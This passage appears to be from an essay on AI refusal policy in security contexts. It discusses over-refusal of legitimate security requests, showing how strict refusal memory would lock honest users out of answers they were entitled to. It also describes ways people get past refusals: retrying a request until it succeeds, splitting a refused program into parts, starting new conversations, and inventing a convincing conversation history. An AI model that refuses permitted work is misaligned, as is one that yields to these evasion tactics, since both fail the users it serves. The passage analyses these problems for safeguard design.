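A provider could make refusals last by recording them and treating later requests more strictly. This is most justified when the user repeats a request or adds only praise, because nothing relevant has changed. In the earlier example, where ten attempts raised a 5% success rate to about 40%, reusing the first decision for each repeat would keep the rate at 5%. If the record covered the whole account, starting a new conversation wouldn't get around a refusal, and the provider could also notice a user asking for the parts of a refused program one at a time.

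A strict memory of refusals also preserves the mistaken ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 security requests are malicious, and that a model refuses nine of those and 12.2% of the rest, the rate in the competition. It would refuse about 130 requests, of which 121 would be legitimate. The share of malicious requests is invented, but when most users are honest, most of the people who ask again after a refusal may be honest too. A strict memory would stop many of them from getting an answer they should have received the first time, and a record attached to the account would carry the error into their later work.

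A system could instead record why it refused and check whether the follow-up addresses that reason. Praise or a repeated request would not address it, but a smaller or safer task might, as might proof of permission from a vetting programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak. An unsupported claim of permission would still be hard to judge, because honest users and attackers can make the same claim.

Campbell and colleagues recommend judging intent from more of the conversation, which could help honest users as well as restrict dishonest ones. If a defender had spent several hours of the conversation investigating an intrusion, that history would support a request to analyse the malware involved. Earlier messages would count against someone like the operator of the denial-of-service tool in the Talos logs, whose earlier messages contradicted his story. An attacker who knows that the system weighs earlier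 messages could invent a more convincing history, and no published test appears to have measured how often this works.
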